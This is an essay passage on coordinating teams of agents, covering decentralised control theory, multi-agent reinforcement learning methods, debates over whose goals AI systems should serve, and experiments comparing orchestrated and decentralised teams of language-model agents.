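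This rule isn't linear, because the upstream robot doesn't change its action in proportion to the error. It moves an error of 7 volts further from zero so that the downstream robot can identify it, which makes the action partly a message. Radner's theorem about linear rules doesn't apply, because the upstream robot's action changes what the downstream robot sees.

Witsenhausen proved that a best pair of rules exists, but he didn't find it. He did find that using more than two voltage levels could lower the cost further. Later numerical searches have reached a cost of about 0.17 in a version of the problem where the best linear rules achieve 0.96, but no one has found an exact solution.

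A centre that could see the initial error and control the downstream correction could leave the upstream voltage alone and subtract exactly $x_0$ downstream, with no penalty. But the two robots could do the same if the upstream robot sent its reading over an accurate radio link. The example therefore shows the value of getting a reading to the right place, which need not be a centre. Witsenhausen expected such problems to matter most in systems with distant or moving stations, such as air traffic control, where communication links are subject to noise and delay, and a centre in such a system would depend on those links too.

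The difficulty also depends on how the score couples the two actions. *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, by Bansal and Basar, studies a family of two-stage problems that includes Witsenhausen's and shows that linear rules are best whenever the score contains no product of the two actions. The score in Witsenhausen's problem contains one because the remaining error depends on both robots' changes. If the company instead wanted the downstream robot to estimate the initial error $x_0$, the product would disappear and linear rules would be best.

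### How hard it is to plan for separate agents

Most tasks take more than two steps. The usual model for them is the Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process), in which all agents share one reward but each has its own observations. A policy specifies what an agent does after every sequence of observations it might receive, and a solution is the set of policies with the highest average total reward.

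The number of policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. With two possible actions and two possible observations, an agent acting for $h$ steps has $2^h-1$ situations to plan for, and therefore $2^{2^h-1}$ policies. That makes 128 policies for three steps and more than two billion for five. Two such agents acting for five steps have more than $10^{18}$ pairs of policies.

A single controller has many policies to choose from, but it can summarise what it has seen as probabilities for the possible states and plan from those. An agent in a team also has to consider what its partners may have seen and how they will respond, which depends on their policies. Their best policies also depend on that agent's policy, so a designer can't work out each agent's policy separately.

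Daniel Bernstein and colleagues showed how hard coordination can be in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. They proved that determining whether agents can reach a given average reward is NEXP-complete, even with two agents and a task with fewer steps than states. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose proposed answers a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve all of them in polynomial time, which grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

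The corresponding problem for one controller with partial observations is in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory. These problems can still take a very long time to solve. Most computer scientists expect PSPACE to be smaller than NEXP, but nobody has proved it.

The contrast is sharper if the agents' combined observations always reveal the full state. A controller that received them all would have an ordinary planning problem, solvable in polynomial time. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) note in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* that the problem is still NEXP-complete for separate agents. (MARL is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error.) Splitting the information between agents is therefore enough to make the problem hard.

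This is a good argument for pooling observations while the agents work, but a weaker one for a central planner. A planner that writes policies beforehand for agents that can't communicate has to solve the same NEXP-complete problem. And if the agents can send all their observations to a centre, they may also be able to send them to each other, as the robots with the voltage regulators did.

### What the worst case doesn't tell us

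Bernstein's result means that no method can solve every case quickly, but it doesn't show that a typical repair job is hard. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, the paper with two robots trying to meet, identifies easier types of problem, some of which a computer can solve in polynomial time. It looks especially at cases where one agent's actions don't affect another's surroundings or observations. Zinovi Rabinovich and colleagues showed in 2003 that guaranteeing a result within a fixed margin of the best is also NEXP-hard, so accepting a slightly worse solution doesn't remove the difficulty in general.

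Success on standard tests shows that separate agents can handle these problems in practice only if the tests require it. Tessera and colleagues examined whether they do by training agents on 37 scenarios, including simulated battles, a cooking game and the card game Hanabi. Some agents could remember earlier observations, and others could react only to what they saw at that moment. In a task where hidden facts matter, remembering clues about them should usually help an agent.

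Memory reliably improved the results in only 16 of the 37 scenarios. In the rest, agents without memory did about as well. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that separate agents can cope with divided information. The results also suggest that many Dec-POMDP tasks have much simpler solutions than the worst case would require.

Some of these results may reflect the learning methods more than the tasks. For example, memory made no significant difference in Hanabi, even though players can't see their own cards. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to the standard methods using memory poorly.

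They also tested whether one agent's private information helped predict a teammate's action after accounting for the teammate's own history. It did in 26 scenarios, but this result is hard to interpret. If an agent acts only on its own history, a complete record of that history should leave nothing for a teammate's information to add. The positive results may partly come from incomplete summaries of the histories or errors in estimation. The measure does seem to detect something relevant, because it was positive in 20 per cent of layouts in the original cooking game and 82 per cent in a later version that added hidden information.

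### When an order beats a price

A centre that knows less than its agents must also decide whether to send them orders or prices. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two. In its model, a centre wants the greatest benefit after costs, but only the producer will know the day's costs. The centre must commit in advance to either a quantity or a price, and if it sets a price, the producer chooses the quantity.

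Suppose a robot runs a mobile generator, and the best output on an average day is 10 units. Each extra unit is worth β less than the one before and costs γ more to produce. On some days, every unit costs 1 more than usual to produce. The price is set so that the robot would supply 10 units on an average day.

| | Best output on an expensive day | Output under an order | Output under a price |
|---|---|---|---|
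| β = 4, γ = 1 | 9.8 | 10 | 9 |
| β = 1, γ = 4 | 9.8 | 10 | 9.75 |

In the top row, customers need almost exactly 10 units, but the robot's costs rise slowly, so it cuts its output too much when power becomes more expensive to produce. An order comes closer to the best output. In the bottom row, customers can adapt more easily and the robot's costs rise quickly, so the price works better. If σ² is the variance of the unexpected change in cost per unit, the average advantage of a price over an order is

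$$\frac{\sigma^2(\gamma-\beta)}{2\gamma^2}.$$

Orders are therefore better when β is greater than γ, which can happen even when the company and the robot have the same goal. A price lets the robot use its local information about costs, but it doesn't include information about how quickly the value of power changes as output moves away from 10 units.

Weitzman's condition applies when the centre has to choose one fixed message. If the company could send the robot the whole schedule of benefits, the robot would choose 9.8 units in both cases. A company that can keep correcting its price, as in the crane example, can also avoid much of the error. Even when an order is better, it needs to specify only the output, so the robot can still decide how to produce it.

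### Why similar aims are not enough

Many agents act for different people, so their aims may be similar without being identical. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, by Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, studies cases in which each person delegates to one AI agent and the agents then interact. It separates four conditions for a good outcome: each agent's aims match those of the person it acts for, each agent pursues its aims competently, the agents' aims are similar to one another, and the agents work well together.

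In one example, two self-driving cars can each take a motorway or a beachfront road. A car with a road to itself gets 6 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. If both take the motorway, each gets 3. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they took different roads, they would average 4.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that loyal, competent agents can lose their owners almost everything they could have gained, even if the agents' aims are very nearly the same. The traveller's dilemma, devised by the economist Kaushik Basu, shows how. Two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both agents receive that amount. Otherwise, the agent that named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. They could have 100 each, but an agent that expects its partner to say 100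 gets 101 by saying 99. The partner then does better by saying 98, and this continues until both say 2. Each agent ends up with 98 less than it could have had, even though their rewards never differ by more than 4.

This can't happen if the agents' payoffs are identical, because neither agent can then gain by moving away from the best joint outcome. They can still settle on a worse outcome, as the robots do when they both use C, and Sourbut and colleagues count this as a failure of the agents' collective capabilities, even though their aims are perfectly aligned.

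These proofs show what can go wrong but not how often. Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random games with about ten possible outcomes each. In these games, similar aims affected the owners' welfare more than competence or the ability to work together did, because coordination is fairly easy in small games.

### Less than full control

A convention is the simplest remedy, but it has to depend on something every agent knows. Suppose two robots reach a fallen pole and have a rule that the lower-numbered robot lifts the left end. This works if each robot can see the other and knows that the other can see it. If fog hides one robot, the other may not realise it has anyone to coordinate with.

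*Coordination and Communication in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, 2021) develops a method for agents in this position. When a group of agents has enough common knowledge, each agent uses it to work out the same joint plan and carries out its own part. Otherwise, they act independently. The robots at the pole could therefore plan together in clear weather and go back to their separate rules in fog, without a dispatcher in either case.

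Garrido-Merchán describes a related mathematical result for agents that share part of their history. A designer can treat their problem as one for an imaginary coordinator who sees only the shared part and gives each agent a rule for using its private information. Because all the agents know what the coordinator would know, each can work out the same rules. This can take a lot of computing, but it doesn't require anyone to direct the agents.

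A temporary leader is more useful when the agents face something their rules don't cover. The first robot to reach the failed line might discover that procedure A needs a missing part, tell its partner to use B, and give up its authority once the line is working. The partner can still decide how to carry out B.

The main danger is that a broken radio link will leave two robots giving orders. Computers that store copies of the same data have a similar problem. In Raft, a method that Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014, the computers elect a leader that sends regular signals to the rest. If the signals stop, another computer can become leader if a majority votes for it. If a broken link split a group of five into two and three, only the three could elect a new leader. Robots using this method would need a separate rule for the smaller group, such as working only on jobs that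 don't affect the other robots.

A company can also limit central planning to strongly coupled actions. If twenty robots work in ten pairs, each robot has ten possible sites, and only the members of a pair affect each other, a planner can consider each pair separately and check 1,000 combinations instead of $10^{20}$.

Christianos and colleagues tested a version of their algorithm that uses a network of connections between agents to avoid evaluating every combination of their actions. It achieved the second-highest rewards in their tests, behind only the version that evaluated all the combinations.

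However, the company has to know which actions affect each other. After a storm, two normally separate districts may both draw power through the same line. If the company still plans for them separately, each plan could look safe on its own, but the two plans together could overload the line.

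## Who sets the goal and who scores the work

A company that plans centrally only where its robots' actions are strongly coupled still chooses the measure of success, in this case dead hours, and reads the meters itself. A defender of centralised control can therefore make a narrower claim, that agents may choose their own actions but a shared objective must be set and scored centrally.

By definition, agents share an objective only if the same measure applies to all of them, so somebody has to decide what that measure is. But several people can decide it together, and they don't have to stay involved afterwards. The need for someone or something to score the agents' work depends more on the task. It is greatest while agents are still learning, because they have to find out whether their last action was any good.

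### A critic that sees everything

Engineers often train teams of agents with a method called centralised training with decentralised execution, which uses information during training that the agents won't have during execution. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) credits Kraemer and Banerjee with the first version, in 2016, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the dominant approach for cooperative agents.

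Schroeder de Witt explains why engineers want this combination. A single policy for the whole team can produce any joint behaviour, but separate agents can't simply carry out that policy, and it becomes harder to learn as the team grows. Agents that learn alone avoid both problems, but each has to learn while its partners' behaviour keeps changing.

One widely used algorithm is MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation). Each agent has a policy that turns its own observations into probabilities for its next action. A single critic, which is a program that predicts how well the team will do, has access to the full state of a simulated world. Training repeats four steps:

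1. The agents act in the simulator, each using only its own observations.
2. The critic predicts the team's future score from the full state, before and after they act.
3. The training program compares the first prediction with what happened next. If the team did better than predicted, it makes each agent's action more likely in that situation. If the team did worse, it makes the action less likely.
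4. The program adjusts the critic so that its next predictions are closer to the results.

Suppose the critic predicts 30 more dead hours for the repair fleet. The next step adds 4, and the critic then predicts another 20. The expected total has fallen to 24, so the program makes every robot's latest action more likely. MAPPO limits how much one update can change an action's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, if an action starts with a probability of 0.5, the update stops pushing the probability up once it reaches 0.6.

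After training, the engineers remove the critic and send the robots out with only their policies.

A robot that drove the wrong way while the other robots did good work is also rewarded for the six saved hours. *TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues, 2026) points out that a critic using only the state makes learning more stable but doesn't solve credit assignment. A critic that also uses every agent's action can help with both.

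In this method, the designer sets the objective, the simulator and critic score the work, and a single training process produces every robot's policy. Three of the four jobs of control are central, and the robots only choose the actions. This is close to the team that Pratt and Zeckhauser describe, and anyone who thinks that team is still centrally controlled, only in advance, can say the same here. But the robots never receive orders from the critic, and nobody has to score them once they are working unless the company wants to retrain them.

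The method also has practical limits. It needs a separate training phase, and *A Modular Perspective* notes that training becomes more demanding and complex as the number of agents grows. Saleh Abadi and colleagues add that removing the critic leaves an "information gap". For example, a critic might have data showing that a bridge is down and reward a robot for taking a detour, even though the robot cannot tell when it needs one. Good results in training can therefore overstate how well the robots will do alone.

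Their remedy runs the critic twice at every step, once on the full state and once on only what the agent can observe. If the two estimates agree on whether an action did better or worse than expected, the policy learns from the local one. If they disagree, the program uses the full-state estimate to correct the local one. In tests on three simulated tasks, including a wildfire where crews and fires come and go, the method did best in eight of nine set-ups against six other methods of centralised training. Local information was therefore often enough to judge an action, but the program needed the full state to detect when it wasn't.

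### Training without a central critic

IPPO (independent proximal policy optimisation) gives each agent its own critic, which uses only that agent's observations. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* compares IPPO with MAPPO on a simulated system of four deteriorating components, each with its own agent to inspect and repair it. The researchers varied how many components had to work for the system to run. The systems were small enough that they could also compute a nearly optimal central policy. The table gives the long-run costs from the best of ten training runs.

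| Components that must work | Nearly optimal central policy | MAPPO, central critic | IPPO, local critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of four | 50.4 | 54.2 | 54.8 |
| Any two | 138.6 | 148.1 | 146.0 |
| Any three | 303.9 | 310.4 | 310.6 |
| All four | 747.5 | 748.2 | 749.2 |

The central critic made little difference, and the agents did slightly better without it when two components were needed. Both methods did much worse than the central policy only when the system had spare components. In the top row, a learner that chose all four actions together came within 1 per cent of the nearly optimal cost. Policies that received every agent's information but chose their actions separately were 6.8 per cent above that cost. Here the agents seem to have lost more from choosing separately than from lacking a central critic.

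However, these agents had help from a shared neural network, which let each learn from the others' experience, and from a common reward that covered the whole system. According to *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents without a shared network can specialise more in their own roles, but training usually takes more rounds.

Designers can also send agents a shared score without training them together. In *MARLEM* (2026), a simulation framework for local energy markets, each agent can learn its own policy while receiving shared figures on the market's performance. A person or program has to calculate these figures but doesn't need to know what any agent should do. Similarly, the centre in Ygge and Akkermans's office building only broadcast an average.

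*Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (Martinez, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes even more central control. Its agents learn without a central critic or messages, but each starts with two world models that engineers have already trained. One summarises the agent's surroundings, and the other predicts what each available action would lead to, including how other agents would respond. On three simulated tasks, the method beat the best decentralised alternative by 10.67, 6.46 and 0.33 points on a normalised scale. The paper doesn't compare it with methods that use a central critic. Training the second model also required a simulator that could be reset at will, which means much of the central work happened before the agents began learning for themselves.

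### When agents can score their own work

Agents don't need a separate judge if they can all see the result and check it in the same way. Polanyi's helpers can see whether a piece fits, and Carlini's coding agents could run the tests themselves, though somebody still had to write those tests. The agents also have to test their combined work, because two changes to a program can each pass when tested alone but fail when put together.

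Scoring can also be local if the objective is a sum of local results and each agent affects only its own part. If the districts fail separately, a robot that minimises dead hours in its own district also minimises its contribution to the total. A sum alone isn't enough, because total dead hours are still a sum over districts when one robot restores its own district by overloading the next. The company has to score each robot on every district it affects. If a robot affects its own district and four neighbours, scoring it on those five is enough, because its choices don't change the dead hours anywhere else.

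When nobody can observe an action's full effect, agents or their designers may be able to estimate it by sampling. Martinez and colleagues restart their simulator from a recorded situation, try every action available to one agent, let the others respond, and average the results of several runs. Unlike difference rewards, which hold the other agents' actions fixed, this method lets teammates adapt.

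Sampling takes many runs if the results vary widely. If the outcome typically varies by 10 hours from one run to the next, 100 runs give an average with a standard error of one hour, and halving that error takes 400 runs. Rare disasters are a bigger problem. If an action blacks out the city once in a thousand runs, a sample of 100 will miss this about 90 per cent of the time. The estimate also depends on the simulator, which may be wrong about what the company wants to know.

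None of these methods works well when success can only be measured late and for the whole system. Suppose the company wants the network to survive the next severe winter. The robots make 10,000 repairs over the summer, and in spring the company gets one number for the whole network. No robot could see that number while it was working, and the number doesn't show which repairs mattered. The company also can't rerun the winter without robot 7 to measure what that robot contributed.

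This is the best case for a central judge, because somebody with records from the whole network is more likely to predict which repairs will matter. A critic does the same thing in training, by predicting the final result so that the agents can learn straight away. But the company could copy a good prediction program to every robot, if the robots had the data to run it. It could also collect meter readings in spring without anyone having directed the robots in winter.

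### When local scores replace the goal

A company that can't measure its real goal in time usually measures something easier, such as the number of repairs or the state of each cable. These proxies can mislead agents even when each one looks sensible.

Suppose two cables feed a pumping station and both have failed, but either could carry the whole load. Robot 1 can repair one cable at a cost of 50, and robot 2 can repair the other at a cost of 30. If neither does, the station stops, which costs the company 240.

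| | Robot 2 waits | Robot 2 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 waits | 240 | 30 |
| Robot 1 repairs | 50 | 80 |

The best result is for robot 2 to make the repair alone, at a total cost of 30. Suppose the company replaces the joint cost with a separate score for each robot, choosing the scores so that their sum comes as close as possible to the costs in the table. Each robot then chooses the action with the lower average cost across its partner's two possible actions. Repairing averages 65 for robot 1 and 55 for robot 2, while waiting averages 135 and 145. Both robots therefore make the repair, and the company pays 80 instead of 30.

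If the station needed both cables, a single repair would cost money without preventing the failure. The total would then be 290 if only robot 1 made a repair, 270 if only robot 2 did, and 80 if both did. Robot 1's average would be 185 if it repaired and 255 if it waited, so repairing would look better by 70, as before. Robot 2's advantage from repairing would also stay the same, at 90. Scoring the robots separately therefore favours two repairs in both systems, although only one system needs them.

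The example uses the cost model from *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The paper proves that separate scores of this kind always lead to two repairs when a failure costs far more than either repair. The larger simulation showed the same weakness. An algorithm that represents the team's value as a sum of one score per agent matched the nearly optimal policy when all four components had to work, but its costs were 15 per cent too high when one working component was enough.

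The robots could avoid the waste without a dispatcher, for example by agreeing that the one with the lower cost makes the repair. But they would need to know that either cable is enough, which they can't learn from their local scores.

### Whether there should be one goal

An accurate score can still be wrong for some of the people it affects. If the company counts every household's hours without service equally, its robots will tend to go first to crowded districts, where one repair reconnects the most people. Villagers may wait for days, and they had no say in choosing the measure.

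LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes three problems. A system's formal objective can be a poor proxy for what its owners want, the owners may be unable to check what the system does, and the system can do exactly what one group wants at another's expense. LaCroix's example is software that predicts crime from past arrests. The arrest records are a biased proxy, and the communities most affected by the software have the least chance to correct it. He concludes that asking whether a system serves "our" goals is incomplete until somebody says whose goals count, which makes it a question of governance.

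In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) doubt that societies have a common goal to find. They believe that many disagreements about values would remain even if people knew more and had longer to think, whereas some writing on AI assumes that people would then agree on what they want. They argue that societies hold together anyway because they have ways of settling conflicts, such as laws, courts, and shared expectations about how to behave.

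Leibo and colleagues call behaviour that meets such expectations "appropriate", and stress that what counts as appropriate depends on the setting. A program that helps write comedy may swear, but one that teaches small children should not. A single standard for every AI system would probably please nobody. They also think that any decision about a shared system will leave some people worse off by their own standards, so a society has to keep the losers engaged as well as satisfy the winners.

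Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, apply a similar view to AI meant to help people live well. They accept that some central direction may be tolerable for preventing harm. But they think central direction towards a good life leads to paternalism or authoritarian rule, because much of the relevant knowledge is local and people weigh the parts of a good life differently. They want many legitimate centres of oversight, with communities able to adapt AI systems to their own values, and to leave one arrangement and start another.

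They also cite evidence that central training narrows the range of views. Sorensen and others found that language models' answers varied less after standard alignment training and resembled the spread of human opinion less closely. This suggests that one widely used training process can suppress disagreement without anyone intending it, though it doesn't show that every central author would have the same effect.

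These are objections to having a single objective, so they would apply even without a central planner. Imagine a million AI agents with no orchestrator, all maximising the same measure of human flourishing. Each agent decides for itself, based on what it knows about the people it serves. If the measure left out a religious community's idea of a good life, that community would lose just as much as it would under a central controller. It might lose more, because the agents would know enough about each member to pursue the wrong goal effectively.

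Conversely, control can be centralised without a shared objective. A control tower directs rival airlines' aircraft without making the airlines want the same thing, though somebody might object to its power for other reasons.

Laukkonen and colleagues' point about local knowledge is closer to Hayek's doubts about a complete ranking of ends than to his argument against a dispatcher who assigns actions. Letting the agents choose their own actions therefore doesn't answer their point.

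### A thin goal with many local aims

One reply is that people can disagree about most things and still share a thin goal, one that leaves open most questions about how to live. Leibo and colleagues test this with what looks like an easy case, preventing AI from killing everybody. Hardly anyone wants to die, yet people argue about the goal because pursuing it takes money and attention that some would rather spend on caring for the sick or preventing dangerous concentrations of power. People can agree that an outcome is bad and still disagree about how much to give up to avoid it.

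That is a strong objection to a thin goal that agents are supposed to maximise, since they could always do more for it, but a weaker objection to a minimum standard. Suppose several towns share twenty repair robots and agree only that no home should go without power for more than 48 hours. After an ordinary storm, meeting this standard might take twelve robots, and each town could use its share of the other eight as it liked. One town might put its school first and another its market.

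After a severe storm, meeting the standard might take 25 robots. The towns would then have to decide whose homes stay dark, and the 48-hour rule doesn't specify how. A thin goal therefore leaves room for local aims only while there are enough resources to meet it. When there aren't, people need either a fuller ranking or a procedure they accept for choosing.

Common rules go further than a minimum standard because they don't require a common goal. The towns could agree on how to bid for a robot and who settles disputes, just as the parts of Ngo's coalitional agents could trade predictions and vote even if they have different goals. Laukkonen and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which communities would choose their own aims within safety limits and their agents would interact through shared technical protocols.

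But rules aren't neutral either. If the towns bid money for robots, the richest town will usually win, and if they take turns, the town with the most damage may have to wait. Laukkonen and colleagues would build on values that recur in many cultures, such as physical safety and the freedom to form relationships. They admit that some traditions rank these below collective stability, and that choosing values that support pluralism is itself a moral choice.

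Someone also has to write the common rules, but many people can take part. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which about a thousand people, chosen to represent the public, drafted principles for a language model made by Anthropic. The resulting model was less biased on several social measures and did equally well on standard tests. Separately, OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people and changed parts of its published rules for its models where they differed from public opinion. The company decided which proposals to accept and rejected some as too risky.

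Another drawback of replacing a shared objective with common rules is that a town that wanted more robots might overstate its damage, because the towns would no longer form a team. Division managers exaggerate similarly in Alonso and colleagues' model. The towns would therefore need inspections or penalties that a single fleet could do without.

Many tasks don't require this trade-off. People who disagree about religion can still want the same compiler to work, and each town can give its own robots one objective while dealing with its neighbours through common rules. Leibo and colleagues likewise expect different communities to adapt many specialised AI systems to their own needs. The pluralist objection is strongest when one objective covers people who can't change it or leave.

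## Experiments with teams of language-model agents

Researchers can give a team of AI agents an uncontroversial goal, such as answering a question about a company's accounts, and so test centralised control without first settling whose values count. A clean test would compare two teams that have the same models, amount of computing and chances to check their work, and differ only in who decides what each agent does. Most experiments so far have also varied something else.

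### Five ways to organise the same models

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five arrangements, using nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic:

- One agent does the whole task.
- Independent agents work apart, and a program joins their answers together.
- In a centralised team, the agents communicate only with an orchestrator.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents exchange messages in rounds of debate until they reach a consensus.
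- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its other agents can also send each other some messages.

They tried these arrangements on six sets of tasks. One model was no longer available for two of the sets, which left 260 combinations. For five of the sets, the table shows a single agent's success rate and the relative change in that rate with each kind of team.

| Tasks | One agent's success rate | Centralised team | Decentralised team | Independent agents |
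|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

The remaining set involved typing commands to run a computer. On these tasks, centralised teams did 19.2 per cent worse than a single agent, and independent agents did 1.7 per cent better.

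On financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator had a success rate 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent's, but most of that gain also appeared in teams without one. Success rose from 34.9 per cent with one agent to about 55 per cent with independent agents, 60.9 per cent with debate and 63.1 per cent with an orchestrator. Replacing debate with an orchestrator therefore added about two percentage points, out of a total gain of 28 over a single agent. With 50 questions and nine models, chance could easily produce a gap of two points. Hybrid teams, which had both an orchestrator and messages between the other agents, scored 60.4 per cent.

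Every kind of team did badly at crafting, with losses from 39.1 per cent for hybrid teams to 70 per cent for independent agents. Each step in these tasks depends on the one before. To make a diorite wall, for example, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, which could be looked up instantly, and another check the inventory, which every agent could see. Only the third agent did necessary work. By contrast, three agents answering a question about a merger can research the news, the company's filings and the effect on operations at the same time.

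A single agent is also the most centralised of the five arrangements, because it chooses every action and has access to the whole history. The crafting results therefore support using a single agent for tightly coupled steps, but not an orchestrator, which has to rely on messages from its workers.

The agents in the decentralised teams had to agree on a joint answer, so they had less freedom than the word "decentralised" suggests. No team in the experiment worked like Carlini's, in which each coding agent chose a task and did it.

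Kim and colleagues overstate the statistical support for what they describe as their most robust finding, that extra agents bring diminishing or negative returns once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. The result that passed both of their stricter tests was that teams also tend to do well on tasks where a single agent does well. The result that extra agents help less on such tasks passed neither test at the usual 5 per cent level. Decentralised teams also outperformed a single agent at office work, where the single agent's success rate of 62.9 per cent was already above the threshold.

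The researchers also fitted a formula that predicts success from the model's ability, the task and several measures of how the team coordinates. On combinations left out of the fitting, it accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in success (an R² of 0.373). A much simpler formula, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, accounted for 36 per cent, so the measures of coordination added very little. The full formula picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the combinations left out, but these came from the same six sets of tasks used in the fitting. Predicting success rates on a new set was much harder.

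All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the threshold is real, newer models will exceed it on more tasks, so teams like these will help on fewer.

### The value of checking and trying again

Kim and colleagues also used records of the agents' work to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. By this measure, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams, which seems to favour orchestrators. Measured by failed tasks, however, amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Independent agents did worst, failing on 63 per cent of tasks, compared with about 53 per cent for a single agent.

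The independent agents also had nobody to check their work, and the program that joined their answers didn't compare them or take a vote. The difference between their figure of 17.2 and the 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator therefore reflects both the orchestrator and the presence of any check at all. Decentralised teams, whose agents challenged each other's claims in debate, had a figure of 7.8, so about three quarters of the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 can occur without an orchestrator.

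Orchestrators had a smaller advantage in reducing omissions and contradictions. Agents left out information they needed at a rate of 8.3 per cent in centralised teams, 11.2 per cent in decentralised teams and 24.1 per cent when they worked independently. Contradiction rates followed the same order, at 9.1, 11.5 and 16.8 per cent. But letting workers message each other in a team with an orchestrator increased misunderstandings and clashes over tasks. The rate was 12.4 per cent in these hybrid teams, compared with 1.8 per cent in centralised teams and 3.2 per cent in decentralised ones.

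Retrying a failed task can matter as much as checking the answer. In *Why Coase needs Hayek*, the writer Rohit Krishnan describes a test of three arrangements on 15 tasks he wrote himself, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis (which involved framing a subject and weighing trade-offs). In the first, a strong model worked alone. In the second, an orchestrator divided each task among three workers, had their combined answer criticised, and revised it. In the third, three models bid for each task, a judge assessed the winner's answer, and another model could try if that answer failed.

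| | Average score out of 10 | Average on reasoning | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 7.2 | 7.1 | $1.34 |
| One model | 7.2 | 5.1 | $1.69 |
| Orchestrator | 6.7 | 5.2 | $5.33 |

Fifteen tasks are too few to rank the three arrangements. The market's lead on reasoning came mostly from one probability problem, whose correct answer, 10/33, appeared only in the market's runs. One problem marked out of ten can move a five-problem average by two points, which is the market's whole lead over one model. If every task counts equally, the market averaged about 7.3 on the ten tasks outside reasoning, slightly behind the orchestrator at about 7.5, though it was still much cheaper. One model averaged about 8.3 on the same tasks.

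Krishnan credits retries for the market's success on reasoning. The orchestrator's team checked its work too, but it revised a single combined answer, whereas the market could discard a bad answer and start again with a different model. Retrying doesn't require bids. If a model solves a problem half the time and a judge always recognises a correct answer, allowing a second independent attempt raises the chance of success to 75 per cent. Even if the judge wrongly accepts 30 per cent of incorrect answers, the chance is 67.5 per cent. Krishnan didn't test a single model with a judge and a second attempt, so his results don't show how much of the success came from the market and how much from retries.

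The bidding worked poorly. The models were bad at predicting which tasks they could do, and in four of the 15 coding runs no model ended up with the job. GPT-5.2 got the job in nine of the other 11. Coding also suited the single model because it could keep track of the whole design, although the orchestrator did better on a task that involved reorganising a program into separate parts.

### An auction for the right to act

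Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a market in which the agents don't have to judge their own ability. It develops an idea that the computer scientist Eric Baum tried in the 1990s with much simpler agents. All the agents in a group use the same language model but have different instructions. Each has a condition for when it should act, a fixed bid and a balance of virtual money. A task proceeds as follows:

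1. Each agent checks whether its condition fits the current state of the task.
2. Among the agents whose conditions fit, the highest bidder takes the next action.
3. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The agent that acts first pays the system instead.
4. The agents repeat these steps until the task ends, and the last one to act receives the reward for the result.

Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor bids 4 and a verifier bids 6, and they act in that order. A correct answer earns 10.

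| | Pays | Receives | Gain if the answer is right | Gain if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2 | 4 from the executor | +2 | +2 |
| Executor | 4 | 6 from the verifier | +2 | +2 |
| Verifier | 6 | 10 or nothing | +4 | −6 |

An agent earns money by leaving the task in a state that the next agent will pay for. These payments assign credit to each agent, and nobody has to calculate what would have happened without that agent.

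When an agent runs out of money, the program removes it and can then add a corrected version of it or a slightly altered copy of the richest agent. The first time a new agent's condition is met, the program sets the agent's bid just above the highest competing bid, so that the agent gets at least one turn. The bid never changes after that. Agents also pay regular rent, so those that never act eventually run out of money and are removed.

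These rules can eventually identify a poor executor. Suppose its work leads to a correct answer only 30 per cent of the time, so a turn after it is worth 3 on average. The verifier that bids 6 loses 3 per task and goes bankrupt, though it is not at fault. If a replacement has no rivals, its bid starts near zero and it makes a profit. The program then makes copies of it that bid slightly more, until the bids approach 3. The executor now pays 4 for each turn and receives at most 3, so it goes bankrupt too.

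Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid approaches the value of the best available agent's action. The proof assumes that the same situation keeps recurring, that average payoffs stay constant, and that good new agents keep appearing. The assumption about payoffs is doubtful while the group is changing, because what an agent earns depends on who acts next. The researchers also tried letting language models set the bids, but the fixed rule worked better.

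The system has no orchestrator, but much of it is centrally controlled. The designers choose the reward and write the first agents' instructions, often giving them roles such as planner or verifier. One program runs every auction, keeps all the balances, charges the rent, and sets the group's minimum and maximum size. It also selects which agents to copy or correct. If an agent goes bankrupt during a training task, the program removes it, restores the other agents' earlier balances and runs the task again. The agents decide only whether to offer to act and what to do if they win the auction.

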